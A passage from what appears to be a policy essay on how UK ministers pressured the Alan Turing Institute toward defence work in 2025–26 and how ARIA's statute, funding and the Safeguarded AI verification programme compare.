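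Each member can nominate a trustee, and the board makes the final choice. Independent trustees hold at least as many seats as the members' nominees, and the independent chair has the casting vote. The board also hires the chief executive. On Hanretty and Koop's questions about leadership, the Turing therefore looks more independent of ministers than UK AISI or the US centre.

EPSRC, a founder of the Turing and its largest source of flexible income, had already used its money to change these rules. After EPSRC reviewed the institute, Research Live (2024) reported that future core funding would depend on a new governance structure, a clearer strategy and a five-year financial plan. Jean Innes, then the chief executive, wrote in EPSRC's *Alan Turing Institute QQR Final Report* (2024) that the institute had updated its constitution "in line with the requirements of EPSRC" and the review panel.

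The table uses figures from the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*. The Commission regulates charities in England and Wales.

| Year to March | Total income | Government grants | Government contracts | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £37.3m | £19.0m | £2.9m | 59% |
| 2022 | £51.1m | £35.0m | £2.7m | 74% |
| 2023 | £52.5m | £32.1m | £5.6m | 72% |
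| 2024 | £45.0m | £21.9m | £9.0m | 69% |
| 2025 | £49.0m | £24.2m | £12.9m | 76% |

Contracts account for about two-thirds of the growth in the Turing's government money since 2021. Its trading subsidiary, which receives the income from its defence and security partnership, brought in £14.4 million in the year to March 2025. The institute was therefore already getting a good part of its income from defence work before any minister told it to do so.

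The core grant was harder to replace than a contract because the Turing could spend it on running costs. EPSRC gave the institute £17.8 million for these costs in 2024–25, equal to more than half of its wage bill. The institute ran a £9.2 million deficit that year and had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months by its own estimate of operating costs.

EPSRC awarded the Alan Turing Institute £100 million in May 2024 for the five years to March 2029, but the award came with a review halfway through. Of the total, £63 million was for the three years from April 2026.

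### The letter of July 2025

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had renamed UK AISI five months earlier to stress security, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quotes Kyle acknowledging that the institute was independent. But he wanted it to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (AI that Britain controls for itself), and to have leaders who reflected that focus. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes his instruction that non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new priorities.

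BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter. He said the Turing should keep the money it needed to carry out its reforms, but that the government might review its "longer-term funding arrangement" the following year. According to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025), he also said the reforms should make the institute less dependent on government funding from 2026–27. It was odd to combine this aim with a turn to defence, which has few customers other than governments.

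The letter had no legal force. Kyle could not instruct the trustees, and EPSRC is also formally separate from ministers. British research funders follow the Haldane principle, under which experts decide which research proposals to fund. But the principle covers individual proposals and does not guarantee any national institute's existence. Kyle could therefore put pressure on the institute's research by bringing up its long-term funding, without overruling any expert panel.

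Innes and Gurr soon agreed. In their reply, quoted in The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*, they confirmed that the Turing would "step up its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", and called this a duty at a time of national need. The trustees may well have believed this, but agreeing was also prudent because they had only seven months of reserves.

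### The staff complaint and the regulator

Relations inside the institute were already bad. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in its leaders. By August 2025 the Turing had told about 50 of its more than 400 staff that they might lose their jobs, and a group of staff complained to the Charity Commission about its governance and culture. Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints* reports that the group raised eight concerns and warned that the government's threats over funding could cause the institute to collapse.

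UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, had earlier received an anonymous complaint and passed it to the Turing's whistleblowing team. UKRI said it did not investigate directly because the Turing was an independent legal entity. The institute said an independent investigation had found no concerns. Although the government had respected the Turing's independence when staff asked for help, it did not do so when a minister wanted new leaders.

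Innes resigned on 27 August, and the news became public in early September. By then the Charity Commission had opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Innes said that her work on the new strategy was finishing and that it was the right time for someone else to take over. Many of her staff had in effect asked for a change of leadership, as Kyle had, so his letter may not have been decisive.

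The Commission eventually issued formal advice and guidance to the trustees. This is one of its milder responses; in serious cases it can open a statutory inquiry and remove trustees. Jennifer Sigafoos, a charity law academic, interpreted the guidance as a sign that the regulator was not fully satisfied with how the trustees had acted. Charity law offers research only limited protection, because the Commission can remind trustees to think for themselves but has no power over the minister who is pressing them.

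### What closed and what grew

The Turing decided on its largest research cut, the loss of 78 projects, in the year to March 2025. Computer Weekly attributes the cut to Kyle's letter, but he wrote it after those decisions were made. The institute had reviewed more than 100 projects to meet EPSRC's conditions and its board's new strategy. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of 104 projects would continue, which would mean 82 had gone. The difference between 78 and 82 probably reflects counts on different dates.

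Some of the 78 ended early, some had already finished, and others continued outside the institute. Press reports at the time said the Turing was giving up work on online safety, the housing crisis and health inequality.

The letter had more influence on what came next. In October 2025 the institute announced a mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). One of its tools, Smoke and Mirrors, simulates an industrial control system. Malicious software placed in the simulation behaves as if it had reached a real power station or waterworks, and the tool reports what the software tried to do. The mission also develops tests of how well AI agents can defend such systems. Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, advised the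 board on what else the institute could do for defence.

The October programme kept environment and health as major areas, so it changed less than Kyle had asked for. The institute also had solid results in both areas. Turing researchers had supported Aardvark, a weather forecasting system that runs on a desktop computer and, the institute says, is already as accurate as the American weather service's global model. The health team had built an automatic method for making digital copies of patients' hearts and applied it to data from more than 55,000 people.

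### Further pressure in 2026

The pressure continued after Kyle left the technology department. In a September 2025 answer, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government was working with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports the results of the midway review in April 2026. The independent panel found clear scientific excellence, but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended to the institute's funder a single mission "with national resilience, security and defence at its core". A minister had requested this change nine months earlier.

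The panel also wanted the Turing to bring back external scientific advice, agree a value-for-money test with EPSRC, and give important stakeholders seats on the board. Outside scientists could protect the institute from bad ideas, whatever their source. Board seats could weaken that protection if they went to the departments that want defence research, because the government would then vote on the institute's decisions as well as fund it.

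Gurr left to become permanent chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, and George Williamson, a former official who had worked on national security, became the institute's chief executive, according to *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian summary of a Guardian story. The board formally made the appointment, but it chose the sort of leader Kyle had wanted.

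UKRI gave the Turing until September 2026 to produce a plan for others to assess. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that an academic review had found "positive progress". Neither review led to an announced cut in the core grant, which should rise to £20 million in 2026–27 under the 2024 award. The threat of a cut therefore seems to have worked without being carried out.

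Williamson has interpreted the new mission broadly. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports that in October he argued that Britain should not depend on foreign AI that others can restrict or switch off. He proposed smaller models that Britain would own. He also spoke of weather forecasting, agriculture and detecting disinformation, and described climate problems as part of national security.

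Later that month the Alan Turing Institute advertised two senior research posts at £96,000 to £115,000 a year. One, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, fits Kyle's priorities exactly. The other, *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*, is in a programme that simulates everything from molecules to the climate. Scientists who can describe their work as resilience may be able to continue more of it than the wording of the reviews suggests.

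### Value for money and the freedom to choose

The government's first argument is that the institute relied heavily on public funds, so it was fair for ministers to have "some kind of input", as the technology department told Packer in *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. A national institute also has to do something that its founding universities could not do separately. The institute's 100-plus projects were spread over many subjects and looked rather like a second grant scheme, as reviewers had said before Kyle became minister. Defence is a sensible speciality for a central institute because universities seldom have secure premises or security-cleared staff.

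Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, also supported the change and spoke of an AI arms race. He was not a neutral judge, because Palantir sells data software to the armed forces.

An employee who had consulted colleagues told Packer that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI is useful for many national priorities and a national institute should work on that scale. Researchers could add that defence work is harder to publish. The law treats research as charitable only if its useful results reach the public, and a secret report to the Ministry of Defence does little for public education. Work on harms that security agencies do not study is also dropped, as research on bias was at UK AISI.

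EPSRC had already made a strong case for focus in a review that published its reasons. The case for letting a minister choose the subject by private letter is much weaker, because a government that wants defence research can buy it through contracts, as Britain was increasingly doing. Contracts let the public see what the government ordered, and they leave the core grant free for subjects that scientists consider important. Kyle instead used the threat to the whole institute's future to redirect its work outside those contracts.

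### ARIA's protection in law

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 set up ARIA as a separate legal body. Its designers borrowed from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives individual programme managers a budget and a fair amount of freedom. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* describes the launch of its first seven programmes, on subjects such as synthetic plants and precision neurotechnology.

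Under the Act, ministers can give ARIA directions about its work only in the interests of national security, so they cannot stop a programme merely because they think it is foolish. But the minister decides whether national security requires a direction, and this exception is wider for AI than for synthetic plants. Since 2025 the government has treated most of the dangers that UK AISI studies as security matters, so it could easily defend a direction about an AI programme on those grounds.

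The technology secretary appoints ARIA's chair and other non-executive members, and chose its first chief executive, Ilan Gur. ARIA chooses his successors. The secretary can remove a non-executive member who is unable or unfit to do the job. A policy disagreement is a much weaker ground for removal, though the secretary can wait for the member's term to end.

People also move between ARIA and the government. Vallance sat on ARIA's board before he became the minister accountable for the Turing's reforms. That gave ARIA a supporter in government who understood its work, which probably helps it more than some clauses in its statute, though a future science minister may know ARIA less well.

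Ministers also control ARIA's funding. The Act lets them give it grants on conditions they consider appropriate, and guarantees no amount. The government promised £800 million at the start, which let ARIA plan programmes lasting several years. ARIA has almost no other income, so it depends more on ministers for money than the Turing does, and a minister could write its chair a letter much like Kyle's.

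Ministers can dissolve ARIA through regulations that Parliament approves, but not before February 2032, ten years after the Act became law.

The Act also lets ARIA give particular weight to the potentially large benefits of research with a high risk of failure. ARIA can cite this provision when critics find that most of a programme's projects failed. The Turing had no comparable protection when UKRI assessed its value for money. However, the provision makes ARIA harder to judge, because a failed project may reflect either proper ambition or poor choices.

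### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

ARIA gives programme directors unusual control over what they fund. David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist, designed the Safeguarded AI programme and became its director. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's leaders had to approve the programme's subject, but a ministry did not choose it.

Tests like UK AISI's can reveal dangers but cannot rule them out. Dalrymple wanted guarantees of the kind that engineers give for bridges. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), he, Joar Skalse, Bengio and colleagues set out the three parts this would need. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines the outcomes to avoid. A verifier then checks a proof that the system meets the specification. In a simple version, the proof must show that

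P(unacceptable outcome | π, M) ≤ ε

where π is the system's rule for choosing actions, M is the world model and ε is the largest risk that people have agreed to accept.

Suppose an AI system designs a controller for an electricity grid, and the public will accept at most one chance in 10,000 of a major blackout each year. Engineers could use a small, simple program to check a proof that the controller stays within that limit, so they would not have to trust the AI or understand how it reached its design. They would reject any controller without a proof. Dalrymple calls a system that does this work a gatekeeper.

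The weakness is that the proof applies only to the world model, M. If M leaves out storms that bring down several power lines at once, the proof can be correct and the grid can still black out. Engineers understand the physics of a grid well enough to write a useful M. Nobody can yet write one for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, which is the best reason to doubt that this approach will make general-purpose models safe. Its supporters can reply that the world model may include uncertainty about itself, and that safe control of grids, supply chains and clinical trials would be valuable even if the approach did not work for chatbots.

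The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning systems that could use the tools, and trials in real industries. ARIA intended to give £18 million to one organisation for the machine learning. In late 2025 it decided against this and put more of the programme's effort into the tools. Commercial models were improving quickly at programming and formal mathematics, so there was less reason to pay for a specialised system that they might soon outperform.

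This looks like a good use of ARIA's freedom. A ministry that had announced an £18 million laboratory might have built it anyway to avoid embarrassment. But the change made the programme more dependent on models from the companies whose systems it is meant to make safe, and the US government could restrict those models again. Tools that work with any model, including open-weight ones, would reduce that risk.

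ARIA has published the programme's original thesis, its calls for proposals and the teams it funds. Outside researchers can therefore criticise the theory in detail. It is harder for them to judge how effective the funding has been, because a list of grants does not show which proposals ARIA rejected or what its staff thought of the results.

### The price of ARIA's freedom

Members of the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to request records from ARIA. They can use it to ask the technology department about its dealings with ARIA, and universities about grants they have received from the agency, but the Act does not cover companies with ARIA grants. The National Audit Office checks the agency's accounts, and MPs can question its leaders. An audit usually shows whether ARIA spent its money properly, but not why it funded one proposal over another.

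Ministers argued in 2021 that freedom of information requests would burden ARIA, a small agency, and slow it down. The Campaign for Freedom of Information replied that the law's exemptions already protected sensitive records. A body such as ARIA could also refuse any request that would cost more than £450 to answer. DARPA, the model for ARIA, is subject to American freedom of information law, which makes it difficult to argue that such an agency cannot function under this kind of law.

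Chi Onwurah, then Labour's science spokeswoman, argued that the Freedom of Information Act should cover ARIA. In 2021 the Commons science committee called the planned agency "a brand in search of a product" because the government had not decided what it was for. The Safeguarded AI programme partly answers that criticism, since few ordinary funders would have put £59 million into such a speculative idea.

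ARIA's defenders see the lack of a fixed purpose as an advantage. Dominic Cummings, who pressed for the agency as Boris Johnson's chief adviser, argued that Britain's usual rules on spending and approval drove out unusual ideas and the people who had them. On this view, a committee that must justify every choice to outsiders will choose what is easy to justify. The Turing's experience gives the argument some support. It had to choose projects that satisfied five universities, a research council and several ministries, and it ended up with more than 100.

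ARIA's independence from ministers is a good reason to keep politicians out of the choice of projects, but not a reason for the public to know less about conflicts of interest, such as the lobbying role of its chair, Matt Clifford, at Anthropic. The Act lets ministers make regulations on how ARIA handles such conflicts. To find out which decisions Clifford had stayed out of, an outsider would have to rely on what ARIA chose to publish, or on MPs to ask.

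Parliament could settle this by adding ARIA to the bodies covered by the Freedom of Information Act. That would take some staff time and leave every limit on ministers in place. It might strengthen those limits, because the public could request any letter in which a minister tried to pressure ARIA as Kyle pressured the Turing.
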